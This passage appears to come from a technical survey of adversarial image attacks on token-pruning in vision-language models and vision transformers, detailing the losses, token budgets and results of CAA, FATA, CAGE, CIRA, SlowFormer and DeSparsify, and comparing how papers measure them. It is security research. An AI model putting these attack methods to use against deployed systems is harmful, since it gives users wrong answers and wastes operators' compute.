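Models rank patches differently, so a patch ranked low by one model may be important in another. T-CAA avoids this problem by adding a border that contains nothing relevant to any question. It repeats one small pattern across the border to raise the scores there, and a second pattern across the original image to lower its scores. Using the same pattern on many patches limits how closely the attack can fit the details of the model used to compute it.

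The border covers about 30% of the patches, and its pixels may change by up to 255/255, which means they can take any value. The picture inside may change by up to 16/255. Zhang and colleagues say that the border resembles a natural margin and would be unobtrusive. It may well look harmless, but it isn't a small perturbation in the usual sense, and anyone comparing the image with the original would see it immediately.

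A frame two patches wide also covers 176 of the 576 patches (31%) in LLaVA-1.5's 24 by 24 grid, leaving 20 by 20 for the picture. If the whole image has to fit in the same grid, it must shrink, which could itself make small details harder to read.

On POPE, T-CAA's gap averaged 29.97% over three pairs of models and many pruning configurations. The unpruned targets kept 85.5% of their accuracy on average, so the attack was less selective than the white-box version. With images computed on LLaVA, the gap was 64.9% against a Qwen2.5-VL that kept 10% of its tokens from layer 4 onward. It was 13.8% against a LLaVA-NeXT that pruned gradually, keeping 70%, 35% and 17.5% of its tokens at layers 2, 8 and 16.

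The choice of scoring text made little difference in most cases. Images computed against scores from the last text token also worked on targets that scored with several text tokens. For Qwen2.5-VL with a single cut at layer 2, the gap was 39.4% when the target scored with the last text token and 36.6% when it scored with several.

Removing parts of the attack makes it less clear how the attack works. These tests used images computed on LLaVA and tried them on Qwen2.5-VL, which pruned tokens at one, two or three layers.

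| Version | Full-token accuracy retained | Gap, one cut | Gap, two cuts | Gap, three cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-CAA | 86.0% | 39.4% | 31.8% | 21.6% |
| No pattern on the picture | 96.7% | 22.1% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| Low-ranked patches in place of a border | 90.3% | 24.3% | 21.3% | 11.0% |
| Border without a shared pattern | 69.8% | 14.6% | 20.1% | 20.7% |

With three pruning steps, the border alone had almost no effect. The attack worked only when it also suppressed the scores of tokens inside the image, which lowered the unpruned model's accuracy by about another tenth. The weaker change inside the image therefore matters as much as the conspicuous border. Testing the suppressing pattern with a plain, unaltered border would show how much the border's pattern adds.

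### Lowering important tokens while preserving their content

CAA raises the scores of unimportant patches. An attacker can also lower the scores of important ones, but this usually damages the content that the unpruned model needs. *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss that protects this content.

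Their attack, FATA, requires different access on each of the three models they test:

- On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it uses gradients from the image encoder only. It has no access to the language model, the question, the answer, the pruning method or the token budget.
- On Qwen3.5-9B, it is fully white-box. It uses the language model's gradients and the correct answer, and it runs the pruning methods while computing the attack.
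- On InternVL3.5-8B, it uses losses built around the model's architecture, the pruning methods' own scoring rules and the budgets used in the test.

Only the LLaVA results therefore show what an attacker with the encoder alone could achieve.

On LLaVA, FATA begins with the set T of 64 image tokens that receive the most class-token attention in the clean image. It then minimises the sum of two losses:

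attention loss = Σ s(i), summed over the tokens i in T

semantic loss = 1 − mean over i in T of cos(h(i, clean), h(i, attacked))

The first loss lowers the tokens' attention scores, and the second keeps each token's vector h pointing in its original direction. Both losses apply to the same tokens, so the attack preserves the content of the tokens it lowers in rank. It can change every pixel in the image by up to 2/255, a sixteenth of the limit in CAA's main tests.

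Yan and colleagues tested it with four pruning methods that take their scores from the image encoder: VisionZip, VisPruner, PruMerge and FlowCut. They used four sets of 1,000 images from TextVQA, ScienceQA and VQAv2 (a general question-answering benchmark), and kept only questions that LLaVA answered correctly with the image and incorrectly with a black one. For each method and dataset, they chose the smallest token budget, either 32 or 64 tokens, that preserved at least 80% of the accuracy achieved on clean images with all tokens.

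Their main measure, the conditional blinding rate, includes only questions that the model answered correctly in three conditions: the clean image with all tokens, the clean image with pruning, and the attacked image with all tokens. The rate is the share of these questions that the model got wrong on the attacked image with pruning. It measures compression-specific failure more directly than CAA's gap, which compares only total scores and can't show whether the same questions changed.

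| Attack on LLaVA, limit 2/255 | Full-token accuracy retained | Conditional blinding rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attention loss only | 66.7% | 32.9% |
| Semantic loss only | 98.5% | 14.5% |
| FATA (both) | 96.3% | 22.1% |
| CAA | 89.8% | 15.7% |

The attention loss alone caused the most failures under pruning, but it also cut the unpruned model's accuracy by a third. With the semantic loss added, the unpruned model regained nearly all of that accuracy, and the attack still caused more compression-specific failures than CAA.

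With the semantic loss alone, the attack still made the pruned model fail on 14.5% of the qualifying questions. This version starts from random noise and only tries to restore the clean directions of the 64 tokens, without pushing their ranks down. About two thirds of FATA's rate might therefore come from the ordinary fragility of a model with 32 or 64 tokens, which almost any small change can expose. Testing random noise of the same size would help check this. Lowering the attention scores raised the rate by 7.6 points on average but reduced it in some of the 16 combinations of dataset and pruning method.

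CAA was at a disadvantage in this test because Zhang and colleagues designed it for larger perturbations and for methods that score tokens by text attention. None of the four methods tested scores tokens that way. In some results, the pruned model did better than the full one. On TextVQA, LLaVA answered 77.4% of the CAA images correctly with all its tokens and 82.5% with the 192 that VisionZip kept. These figures show that CAA doesn't carry over well to small perturbations and encoder-based pruning, but they are weak evidence of how it performs under its original conditions.

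The test also differs from normal pruning because, after selecting or merging tokens, Yan and colleagues filled all 576 positions again with copies of the most similar surviving tokens. The language model therefore received a sequence of the original length, but with far less variety. This treats the four methods alike but saves no computation in the language model, and failure rates could differ when the model receives only 32 or 64 tokens.

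Some pruning methods were much more vulnerable than others. With 192 tokens on TextVQA, FATA lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 60.4% under PruMerge, but only from 90.6% to 83.3% under VisPruner. One likely reason is that FATA lowers attention in the encoder's last layer, which may affect scores from other layers differently. In the InternVL version of the attack, Yan and colleagues model PruMerge's score from the last layer and VisPruner's from the one before.

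### Results with greater access

The adapted versions did more damage to the newer models. On Qwen3.5-9B, the unpruned model retained 99.3% of its accuracy and the conditional blinding rate averaged 46.4%. On InternVL3.5-8B, the figures were 93.9% and 40.4%.

These rates aren't directly comparable with LLaVA's 22.1%, because both the attacker's access and the strength of the pruning changed. Yan and colleagues fixed the budgets in advance for these two models, at a ninth of the tokens for open questions and an eighteenth for multiple choice. Pruning to these budgets lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on clean images from 89.6% to 65.1%, or 73% of its full-token accuracy, which would have failed the 80% rule applied to LLaVA. When Qwen3.5 kept a third of its tokens, FATA lowered its accuracy from 80.7% to 72.5%, a loss of 8.2 points compared with 16.6 at the tighter budgets.

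A high conditional rate can also accompany a modest loss in overall accuracy. On TextVQA, Qwen3.5's rate averaged 60.6%, but the attack lowered its pruned accuracy by only 8.6 points. Either few questions met all three conditions, or the attacked images also turned many wrong answers into right ones.

Yan and colleagues found that, on InternVL3.5, the attack made PruMerge drop 62% of the tokens it had originally selected, VisionZip 85%, FlowCut 89% and VisPruner 93%. Two unrelated random selections at these budgets would differ in about 92% of their tokens, so VisPruner's selection overlapped with its original one no more than chance would predict. Even with so few of the original tokens, the model pruned by VisPruner still averaged 50.3% accuracy, down from 65.1%.

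## Attacks computed from the image encoder alone

CAA needs the user's question and gradients from the whole model, and hardly anyone outside the company running a service would have both. The image encoder is much easier to obtain. When it is public, like CLIP in LLaVA-1.5, an attacker can download the same weights. The language model may be secret, and the operator can change the compressor and the token budget at any time.

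An encoder attack also takes far less computation, because the attacker never runs the language model. The attack doesn't depend on the question, so one altered image can cause errors on any question about it. FATA used only the image encoder to attack LLaVA, and CAGE and CIRA do the same for every model they target. CAGE is designed to lower the pruned model's accuracy as much as possible, regardless of the effect on the unpruned model, while CIRA is designed to cause errors that occur only after pruning.

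Both teams computed their images on the exact encoder inside the target model. If an operator retrains the encoder, the published weights only approximate the operator's. The models in both papers are also fully public, including the language model, so neither team tested a closed model with a public encoder, which is the case that motivates the work.

### Damage on the tokens that survive

Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who designed CAGE, began with VEAttack, the encoder attack that supplied the failures for the token-exchange experiment. VEAttack turns the vectors of all the image tokens away from their clean directions. Pruning might be expected to remove some of that damage along with the tokens it discards. To check, the researchers attacked 100 images on LLaVA and ranked each image's tokens by their attention after the attack. They then averaged the distortion of the top K tokens, with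 distortion defined as

d(i) = 1 − cos(h(i, clean), h(i, attacked))

The average was highest for the few top-ranked tokens and fell steadily as K grew, so a compressor that keeps the top-ranked tokens keeps the most distorted ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore call compression a "distortion concentrator" and describe the discarded tokens as "relatively clean". This overstates the difference, because the averages they plot lie roughly between 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to angles of about 76 and 84 degrees. Even the average token had lost most of its original direction.

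They also tested whether VEAttack loses strength by targeting tokens that the compressor later drops. They changed its loss to cover only the top-ranked tokens and ran it against LLaVA with VisionZip at three budgets. The table gives robust accuracy, the share of attacked images on which the model still answers correctly, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Tokens the attack targets | Model keeps 192 | Model keeps 64 | Model keeps 16 |
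|---|---|---|---|
| All 576 | 55.7% | 53.5% | 49.7% |
| Top 192 | 50.7% | 48.8% | 45.3% |
| Top 64 | 53.2% | 48.7% | 44.7% |
| Top 16 | 60.4% | 56.0% | 44.4% |

When the model keeps 16 tokens, accuracy is 49.7% under the full-token attack and 44.4% under the matched attack. The matched attack is the strongest at every budget, but at 64 and 16 tokens it lowers accuracy by only 0.1 and 0.3 points more than the next-strongest attack. The full-token scores are the same as the paper's VQAv2 results, which come from 1,000 questions, so those margins amount to one and three questions.

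A wrong guess about the token budget, the number of tokens the model keeps, can clearly weaken the attack. Concentrating on 16 tokens when the model kept 192 made it weaker than an attack that targeted no particular tokens. An attacker who doesn't know the budget therefore has to spread the effort over a range of possible budgets. Ignoring the lowest-ranked two thirds of the tokens, however, strengthened the attack at every budget.

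### The chance that a token survives

CAGE does this by giving each token a survival probability. Let r be a token's rank, counting from 0, so that a compressor with budget K keeps the token if r is less than K. Suppose the attacker considers every whole number from Kmin to Kmax equally likely as the budget. That makes Kmax − Kmin + 1 possible budgets. A token ranked above Kmin survives all of them, and one at rank Kmax or lower survives none. In between, the budgets that keep it run from r + 1 to Kmax, and there are Kmax − r of those:

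π(r) = (Kmax − r) / (Kmax − Kmin + 1), for Kmin ≤ r < Kmax

There are 161 possible budgets from 32 to 192. The token at rank 100 survives with any budget from 101 to 192, which is 92 of the 161, or 57%. The token at rank 20 always survives, and the token at rank 180 survives with only 12 of the budgets.

The first of CAGE's two objectives, expected feature disruption, is the average distortion weighted by these probabilities:

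L₁ = Σ π(i) d(i) / Σ π(i)

Each budget K keeps exactly K tokens, so the survival probabilities add up to the average budget, which is 104 for CAGE's range of 16 to 192. L₁ is therefore the expected total distortion among the surviving tokens divided by the expected number of survivors. Two thirds of LLaVA's tokens have zero weight, and the top 16 together hold about 15% of the total. Weighting by attention would have put nearly all the weight on a few top-ranked tokens and neglected the middle ranks, which many of the budgets keep.

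### Lifting damaged tokens up the ranking

Raising L₁ damages the tokens that already rank high. Moving a damaged token further up would raise L₁ too, but, as with CAA, the ranking itself gives almost no gradient. Zhang, Liu and colleagues add a second objective, rank distortion alignment. It converts the distortions and the attention scores into two probability distributions and rewards agreement between them:

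L₂ = Σ p(i) log q(i), with p = softmax(d) and q = softmax(s)

The attack maximises L₁ + 0.005 × L₂. It treats p as a fixed target, so the gradient of L₂ with respect to token i's score is p(i) − q(i). The L₂ term therefore pushes up the score of any token whose share of the distortion, p(i), exceeds its share of the attention, q(i), and pushes down the scores of the others.

Unless the code rescales the attention scores, the second term, L₂, should hardly influence the result. Attention scores over 576 tokens average less than 0.002, so their softmax is nearly flat. The distortions vary more, but not enough to make p very uneven, so p(i) − q(i) should be well under a thousandth even before it is multiplied by 0.005. By comparison, a top-ranked token's weight in L₁ is about 0.01.

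In the ablation on VQAv2 with VisionZip, adding L₂ nevertheless lowered robust accuracy by 1.4 to 3.0 points at all six token budgets, including full-token inference. L₁ accounted for most of the attack's improvement over VEAttack. At 64 tokens, accuracy was 53.5% under VEAttack, 45.8% with L₁ alone and 43.0% with both.

L₁ alone, without knowing the budget, beat the matched version of VEAttack at both 64 tokens (45.8% against 48.7%) and 192 (48.5% against 50.7%), so budget mismatch can't explain the whole advantage. Giving the highest ranks the most weight and reducing it gradually down the ranking seems to help as well.

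### Results against five compressors

The main experiment used LLaVA with five compressors: VisionZip, VisPruner, DivPrune, PruMerge and FlowCut, which follows attention through several encoder layers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of GQA, TextVQA and VQAv2 and allowed pixel changes of up to 2/255. The table shows averages across the five compressors for two of the benchmarks.

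| Tokens kept | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, VEAttack | TextVQA, CAGE | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, VEAttack | VQAv2, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 (all) | 57.5% | 34.7% | 26.5% | 74.5% | 55.8% | 49.4% |
| 192 | 56.7% | 33.5% | 23.4% | 73.4% | 55.4% | 47.2% |
| 64 | 53.4% | 31.1% | 18.9% | 69.8% | 54.0% | 45.0% |
| 16 | 40.1% | 25.5% | 15.7% | 61.6% | 50.3% | 42.9% |

CAGE was stronger than VEAttack against every compressor at every budget. The margin was smaller on GQA, where the averages at 64 tokens were 34.9% for CAGE and 40.2% for VEAttack.

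About two thirds of CAGE's advantage over VEAttack on TextVQA with 64 tokens has nothing to do with compression, though, and comes from CAGE being a better attack on the encoder. CAGE lowered accuracy by 12.2 points more than VEAttack with 64 tokens, and by 8.2 points more with all 576.

Pruning lowers LLaVA's clean accuracy, so whether it also makes the model more vulnerable depends on how one adjusts for that drop. Zhang, Liu and colleagues divide robust accuracy by clean accuracy. By that measure, LLaVA seems to become more robust to VEAttack as it keeps fewer tokens, with the ratio on VQAv2 rising from 75% with all tokens to 82% with 16. Under CAGE, the ratio stays around two thirds.

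But LLaVA answers 44.3% of the VQAv2 questions correctly with no image, and this ratio counts those answers as robustness. Subtracting the no-image score from both accuracies gives a better idea of how much the model still gets from the picture. Under CAGE, LLaVA keeps 17% of the image's benefit on VQAv2 with all its tokens and 3% with 64, compared with 34% and 20% on TextVQA. On GQA, the share stays between 42% and 47% at every budget. Under VEAttack, the share barely changes with the budget on TextVQA and VQAv2. So pruning made LLaVA more vulnerable to CAGE on two of the three benchmarks, and an attack that ignored compression would not have shown it.

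Zhang, Liu and colleagues concluded in their January preprint that existing encoder attacks "can substantially overestimate" the robustness of compressed models. In the abstract of the final version, published at ICML in 2026, they wrote that such attacks "cannot fully disclose" the models' vulnerabilities. The later wording fits the evidence better, since VEAttack also failed to expose weaknesses in the uncompressed model.

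DivPrune was the most robust method in most settings. At 64 tokens on VQAv2, it kept 48.3% accuracy under CAGE, compared with 43.0% to 45.2% for the other four. Because DivPrune ignores attention, CAGE can only indirectly influence which tokens it keeps. CAGE's strength also depends on ranking tokens by attention. Ranking them by the size of their value vectors instead left accuracy at 60.6% with VisionZip at 64 tokens, making the attack weaker than VEAttack.

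CAGE's lead also shrinks when the attacker may change the image more. On VQAv2 with VisionZip, the lead was between 6 and 11 points at 2/255. At 8/255 it was about one point at most token budgets, but it was 4.3 points with 16 tokens and zero with 192. Both attacks at 8/255 had already pushed the pruned model below its no-image score, so the score had little further to fall.

CAGE's advantage over VEAttack was much smaller on Qwen2.5-VL. With images resized to give 144 tokens and no further compression, the two attacks differed by 0.1 points on VQAv2 and 4.1 on TextVQA. Qwen's encoder merges neighbouring patches before passing them on, so VEAttack already works on compressed tokens. The largest average gap on this model was 4.6 points, on VQAv2 with 72 tokens.

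### The compression-specific failure rate

Robust accuracy can't separate an error that pruning causes from one that the attack would have caused anyway. Li and colleagues define a rate that does. For a budget K, let S(K) be the questions that the model answers correctly on the clean image both with all its tokens and with K. The compression-specific failure rate is

CSFR(K) = (questions in S(K) that the attacked image leaves right with all tokens and wrong with K) / (all questions in S(K))

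They report it alongside the full-token failure rate, which is the share of questions that the unpruned model answers correctly on the clean image but incorrectly on the attacked one.

The rate is the share of S(K) that the unpruned model still gets right under attack, multiplied by the share of those questions that the pruned model gets wrong. Yan and colleagues report only the second share, as their conditional blinding rate. The difference matters a great deal for an attack that breaks both models, because the first share is then small.

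CAGE is such an attack. In Yan and colleagues' test at 2/255, it had the highest conditional rate of the four attacks, 43.1% against 22.1% for FATA. But it also made the unpruned LLaVA fail on 64.5% of the questions, so a compression-specific failure was possible on only 35.5%. CAGE therefore caused compression-specific failures on roughly 15% of all questions (43.1% of 35.5%). FATA caused them on about 21%, because it made the unpruned model fail on only 5.3%.

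When Li and colleagues allowed changes of up to 4/255, CAGE made the unpruned LLaVA fail on 71% of the TextVQA questions it had answered correctly. CAGE's CSFR in this test averaged between 4.9% and 6.4%, depending on the compressor. A score this low means that a developer would notice the problem in an ordinary full-token test. CAGE is still harmful, since a user who receives a wrong answer is no better off if the unpruned model is wrong too.

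### How CIRA inverts the ranking

CIRA is designed for a high CSFR with few full-token failures. Like FATA, it lowers the attention on important tokens while protecting their content, but it works on the whole ranking instead of a fixed set of 64 tokens.

Its first objective is to maximise the correlation between the tokens' places in the clean ranking and their scores under attack. Places run from 0 for the top token to 1 for the bottom one. The six-token example from earlier in the report, with scores of 0.30, 0.22, 0.14, 0.13, 0.12 and 0.09, starts at a correlation of −0.93, because high scores go with places near 0. If the attack reversed the scores exactly, the correlation would be +0.93. This objective has a smooth gradient and doesn't depend on where the cut-off falls.

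The second objective limits drift, measured by the half-cosine distance used in the exchange experiments (half of CAGE's d(i)). It covers only tokens that the attack has displaced, meaning those kept before the attack but dropped after it under at least one possible budget. Each token's weight is the share of possible budgets under which this happens, which equals the drop in its survival probability. Suppose the budget can be anything from 32 to 192 and a token falls from 20th place to 150th, counting from 1. Every budget kept the token before the attack, but 118 of the 161 budgets, those from 32 to 149, now drop it, so its weight is 0.73.

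CAGE and CIRA both use the probability that a token survives pruning, but CAGE distorts the tokens that are likely to survive, while CIRA preserves those that have become likely to be pruned. The unpruned model still receives these displaced tokens and can use them.

Li and colleagues found that the top eighth of the tokens fell by about half the length of the ranking, while the bottom eighth rose by about three quarters, into the top fifth. The ranking was not fully inverted. The rise of the bottom tokens is the more striking change, because a random shuffle would also leave the top tokens in the middle of the ranking on average. Depending on the budget, between 0.3% and 12.3% of the original top K tokens stayed in the top K. Random selection would keep 5.6% at a budget of 32 and 33% at 192.

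The highest-ranked 10% of the tokens drifted by only 0.124 (an angle of about 41 degrees), and the lowest-ranked 40% drifted by 0.261 (about 61 degrees). In the exchange experiment with VEAttack, even the least distorted third of the failures had an average drift of 0.314.

### Results on LLaVA

The main test used four compressors (VisionZip, VisPruner, PruMerge and FastV) and 1,000 questions each from POPE, TextVQA and MME. Li and colleagues computed one adversarial image per input, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, and reused it for every compressor and token budget. CIRA's CSFR averaged 20.35%, while the unpruned model failed on 6.92% of the questions it had answered correctly before the attack. The average CSFR rose from 12.04% when the model kept 192 tokens to 28.78% when it kept 32.

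PruMerge was the most vulnerable, at 32.0%, as it had been under FATA. VisionZip averaged 18.2%, FastV 16.2% and VisPruner 15.0%. The FastV result is the most surprising because FastV scores tokens by attention inside the language model, and CIRA never uses the language model.

FastV is also the cleanest test of the claim that the attacker needs no knowledge of the compressor, because it played no part in choosing the layers that CIRA uses. CIRA averages the class token's attention over the encoder's last, third-to-last and fifth-to-last layers. Li and colleagues chose these from 14 combinations by trying them on the same three benchmarks with VisionZip, PruMerge and VisPruner. The range of budgets that the attacker assumes mattered little. On POPE with VisionZip, six ranges all gave rates between 16.8% and 18.6%.

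They removed or replaced parts of the attack on VisionZip, with these averages over the three benchmarks:

| Version | CSFR | Full-token failures |
|---|---|---|
| CIRA | 18.2% | 6.9% |
| No rank inversion | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| No preservation | 17.0% | 23.1% |
| Preservation of all tokens equally | 15.7% | 8.7% |

Rank inversion causes nearly all the failures that occur only under compression. Preservation has little effect on the number of these failures, but it keeps the attack from harming the unpruned model. It works better when applied only to the displaced tokens.

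Without rank inversion, CIRA as published should never change the image. It starts from the clean image, where no token has moved, so the preservation loss is zero and has no gradient. Some answers changed anyway, so the experiment must have differed from the published description. The 3.7% is still useful as a rough estimate of how often an almost aimless change to the image flips an answer that was already close to flipping.

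Accuracy over all questions, including those the pruned model originally got wrong, fell by less than the CSFR might suggest, because the CSFR counts only answers that go wrong and the attack also turns some wrong answers right. Averaged over benchmarks, compressors and budgets, the pruned LLaVA lost 11.2 points of accuracy and the unpruned one lost 2.4.

### Results on newer models

Li and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, computing CIRA on each model's own encoder. The rates below are averages of all their entries for each model, with CSFR first and full-token failures second.

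| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRA | 20.4% / 6.9% | 18.1% / 13.2% | 12.5% / 9.8% |
| CAA | 3.2% / 3.3% | 17.9% / 5.8% | 11.0% / 6.8% |
| CAGE | 5.9% / 50.2% | 11.4% / 51.4% | 9.0% / 45.8% |
| VEAttack | 5.5% / 46.0% | 5.9% / 56.7% | 7.1% / 49.7% |

CIRA had a large lead over CAA only on LLaVA. On the newer models, CAA did about as well and harmed the unpruned model less, although it needs far more access to the model. CIRA's lead over CAGE also shrank on these models, and on POPE with InternVL3.5, CAGE had a higher rate than CIRA (9.4% against 6.3%).

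Most of CIRA's success on Qwen3-VL came from TextVQA, where its success rate averaged 37.9%, compared with 8.5% on POPE and 8.1% on MME. Compression alone had already cut the model's TextVQA accuracy on clean images from 88.6% with all tokens to between 28% and 53% with 96 or fewer. The CSFR covers only questions the compressed model could still answer, and many of those answers were probably close to failing even before the attack.

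CIRA's effect on overall accuracy was also less selective. It lowered accuracy by 11.2 points on the pruned Qwen3-VL and 8.8 points on the unpruned one. For InternVL3.5, the losses were 6.4 and 5.0 points. A full-token test would have revealed most of the accuracy loss on these two models but missed many of the individual errors.

### Why CAA scores 47.6% in one paper and 3.2% in another

Zhang and colleagues reported an average compression sensitivity gap of 47.61% for CAA. When Li and colleagues reran CAA on LLaVA, its CSFR was 3.24%, slightly lower than that of CIRA without its main objective. Yan and colleagues also reran CAA and got a third figure, but the three tests differ in nearly every respect.

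| | Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change | 32/255 | 4/255 | 2/255 |
| Compressors | FastV, PyramidDrop, SparseVLM | VisionZip, VisPruner, PruMerge, FastV | VisionZip, VisPruner, PruMerge, FlowCut |
| Tokens kept | 20% in the main tests | 6% to 33% | 6% or 11% |
| Questions | only those that need the image | random sample | only those that need the image |
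| Measure | sensitivity gap | CSFR | conditional blinding rate |
| Average for CAA | 47.6% | 3.2% | 15.7% |

The choice of measure explains very little. In the original test of LLaVA on POPE with FastV, CAA lowered the pruned model's accuracy from 88.42% to 36.33%, so at least 52.1% of the questions went from right to wrong. The unpruned model was wrong on 2.25% of the clean images and 8.04% of the attacked ones. Even if all these errors fell within the 52.1%, compression-specific failures would make up 41.8% of the questions. Dividing by the 88.42% that the pruned model answered correctly before the attack gives a CSFR of at least 47%, not far below the reported gap of 53.0%.

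Differences in compressor and token budget don't explain it either. Li and colleagues also ran CAA against FastV on POPE, and at a budget of 128 tokens (22%), CAA's CSFR was 2.9%.

The choice of questions probably accounts for a factor of about two, because Zhang and colleagues filtered out the POPE questions that a model can get right by guessing. Their 47% might have been around 25% on an unfiltered sample.

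The smaller perturbation is therefore the most likely cause of the remaining difference. With an eighth of the original pixel range, CAA may not be able to raise the lowest-ranked patches above the important ones. The low full-token failure rate of 3.3% is consistent with this, since it suggests that the altered images had little effect of any kind on LLaVA.

But perturbation size can't be the full explanation. At the same 4/255, CAA reached a CSFR of 18.5% against FastV on POPE with InternVL3.5, where pruning alone had lowered the model's scores by less than four points on average. Yan and colleagues allowed only half as large a change to each pixel, yet the conditional rate they measured on LLaVA corresponds to a CSFR of about 14%. Their filtered questions and tighter token budgets would raise that figure, but it is still much higher than the 4.8% that Li and colleagues averaged for CAA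 at 32 tokens.

The two reruns also disagree about the unpruned LLaVA. On TextVQA, CAA lowered its accuracy from 92.0% to 77.4% in Yan and colleagues' test. In Li and colleagues' test, which used a larger perturbation, LLaVA failed on only 3.8% of the questions it had answered correctly before the attack. The papers share five authors, so a difference in expertise probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The two teams may have set up CAA differently. Until someone runs the original code on LLaVA across a range of perturbation sizes, the 3.24% figure is poor evidence of how well CAA works with small perturbations.

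## Attacks that make the model keep more tokens and spend more compute

CAA, FATA, CAGE and CIRA are all designed to make a pruned model answer wrongly while its token budget stays the same. If the budget depends on the input, an attacker can also increase the model's compute without changing its answer. The altered image makes the pruning method keep tokens it would normally discard, so the model runs slower or drains a battery faster. The user still gets a correct answer and has no reason to suspect an attack.

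An attacker cannot make a model with a fixed top-k budget keep more tokens. A method that keeps 64 of 576 image tokens keeps 64 whatever the picture shows, so the later layers do the same amount of work. With an adaptive budget, an attacker can at most cancel all the pruning. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey of attacks that slow models down or waste power, notes that the network's maximum energy use limits attacks of this kind. Attacks on object detectors can add more work, because they can also overload the step that sorts through candidate objects after the network has finished.

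Most of the research concerns three adaptive methods for vision transformers that classify images: ATS, A-ViT and AdaViT.

### Sampling tokens from the running total of scores

Fayyaz, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021) introduced ATS in *Adaptive Token Sampling For Efficient Vision Transformers*. ATS scores each token by multiplying the class token's attention to it by the length of its value vector, then divides the scores by their total so that they sum to one.

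Instead of taking the top K, ATS lays the tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and gives each a stretch as long as its score. It places K evenly spaced points on the line,

1/(2K), 3/(2K), …, (2K − 1)/(2K)

and keeps every token whose stretch contains at least one point. A token that contains several points still counts once. With four tokens and K = 4, the points are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875.

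| Scores | Running totals | Token at each point | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 1, 1, 1, 3 | 2 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |

Fayyaz and colleagues describe the last step slightly differently, as choosing the token with the "nearest" score. If that means the nearest running total, three of the four points in the equal case fall exactly halfway between two tokens, so the number of tokens kept depends on how the code breaks ties. The first case gives two tokens on either reading.

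An attacker who wants ATS to keep every token therefore has to flatten the scores, though they don't have to be exactly equal, as the last row of the table shows. If K equals the number of tokens N, every token survives as long as the running total of the scores stays within 1/(2N) of its value under equal scores. For 196 tokens, that is a tolerance of about 0.0026 at every position, and small imbalances add up from one token to the next. An attacker should find it easy to make ATS keep most tokens but hard to make it keep all of them.

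On DeiT-S, a small classifier that splits an image into 196 patches, ATS cut compute from 4.6 to 2.9 GFLOPs (billions of floating-point operations) per image, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 79.8% to 79.7%. K also caps the number of tokens, and an operator can lower it to suit the hardware.

Flat scores would have the opposite effect on PruMerge, the vision-language method that keeps only outliers, because no token would pass its threshold if all the scores were equal. An attacker would have to create outliers instead. Outliers must score in the highest quarter, so at most 144 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens could be kept, which is 4.5 times the usual 32. The attacks described below all target classifiers, so it's an open question whether an attack on PruMerge could get near 144.

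### Halting scores and learned decisions

A-ViT lets each token drop out at its own depth. As Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues (2024), in *DeSparsify*, describe it, the method reserves one entry of each token's vector for halting. A sigmoid function turns this entry into a score h between 0 and 1 in every layer, and the scores accumulate. Token j stops after the first layer n at which

h(j, 1) + h(j, 2) + … + h(j, n) ≥ 1 − τ

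where τ is a small constant. With τ = 0.01, a token that scores 0.5 in every layer stops after layer 2. A token that scores 0.08 in every layer reaches only 0.96 after twelve layers and never stops. The attacker's job is to keep these scores low, and each one depends on a single entry that changes smoothly with the pixels.

AdaViT instead trains a small decision network inside each transformer block to choose whether to keep each token, each attention head, and the block's attention and feed-forward parts. These yes-or-no choices have no useful gradient, so AdaViT uses Gumbel-Softmax to provide one for training. An attacker can use the same gradient to push every choice towards "keep".

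### One patch for every image

*SlowFormer* (Navaneet, Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can raise a model's compute with one small square patch that works on any image. The attacker optimises the patch's pixels once, on a set of training images, and then pastes it onto every new image. The pixels can take any value, so the patch is plainly visible. It measures 64 by 64 pixels and covers 16 of the 196 tokens, according to the supplement to the 2024 conference version.

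The attacker's objective depends on the method under attack, according to the survey of these attacks in *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026). For A-ViT and AdaViT, the attacker reverses the sign of the training loss term that rewards saving compute. For ATS, the attacker penalises any unevenness in the class token's attention across patches.

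In the survey's figures for a small vision transformer, the patch raised A-ViT's compute from 3.70 to 4.60 GFLOPs, the same as without pruning. It raised ATS from 3.10 to 4.00 GFLOPs and AdaViT from 2.25 to 3.20.

The patch must affect tokens well outside its own area, presumably through attention. It covers only 16 of the 196 tokens, while on ordinary images A-ViT skips about 28% of the token computations in DeiT-S, equivalent to 55 tokens. The supplement also describes A-ViT patches optimised from different starting points. All of them removed nearly all the savings, so a defender who learned to recognise one would not be much safer.

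SlowFormer's patches also reduced accuracy. The survey lists losses of between 76.5 and 78.2 percentage points, which leaves almost no accuracy, and an operator would notice that long before the extra energy use. The attacker can add a term to the attack objective that protects accuracy, but how well this works seems to depend on the method. Yehezkel and colleagues placed their own 64 by 64 patch in the upper left corner of the image. It cancelled all of A-ViT's savings and lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 71.0%. Against ATS, accuracy fell to 4.6%.

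### Perturbations that leave the answer alone

DeSparsify, the attack by Yehezkel and colleagues, makes small changes across the whole image instead, with a limit of 16/255. It uses projected gradient descent to minimise the sum of two losses:

attack loss + λ × classification loss

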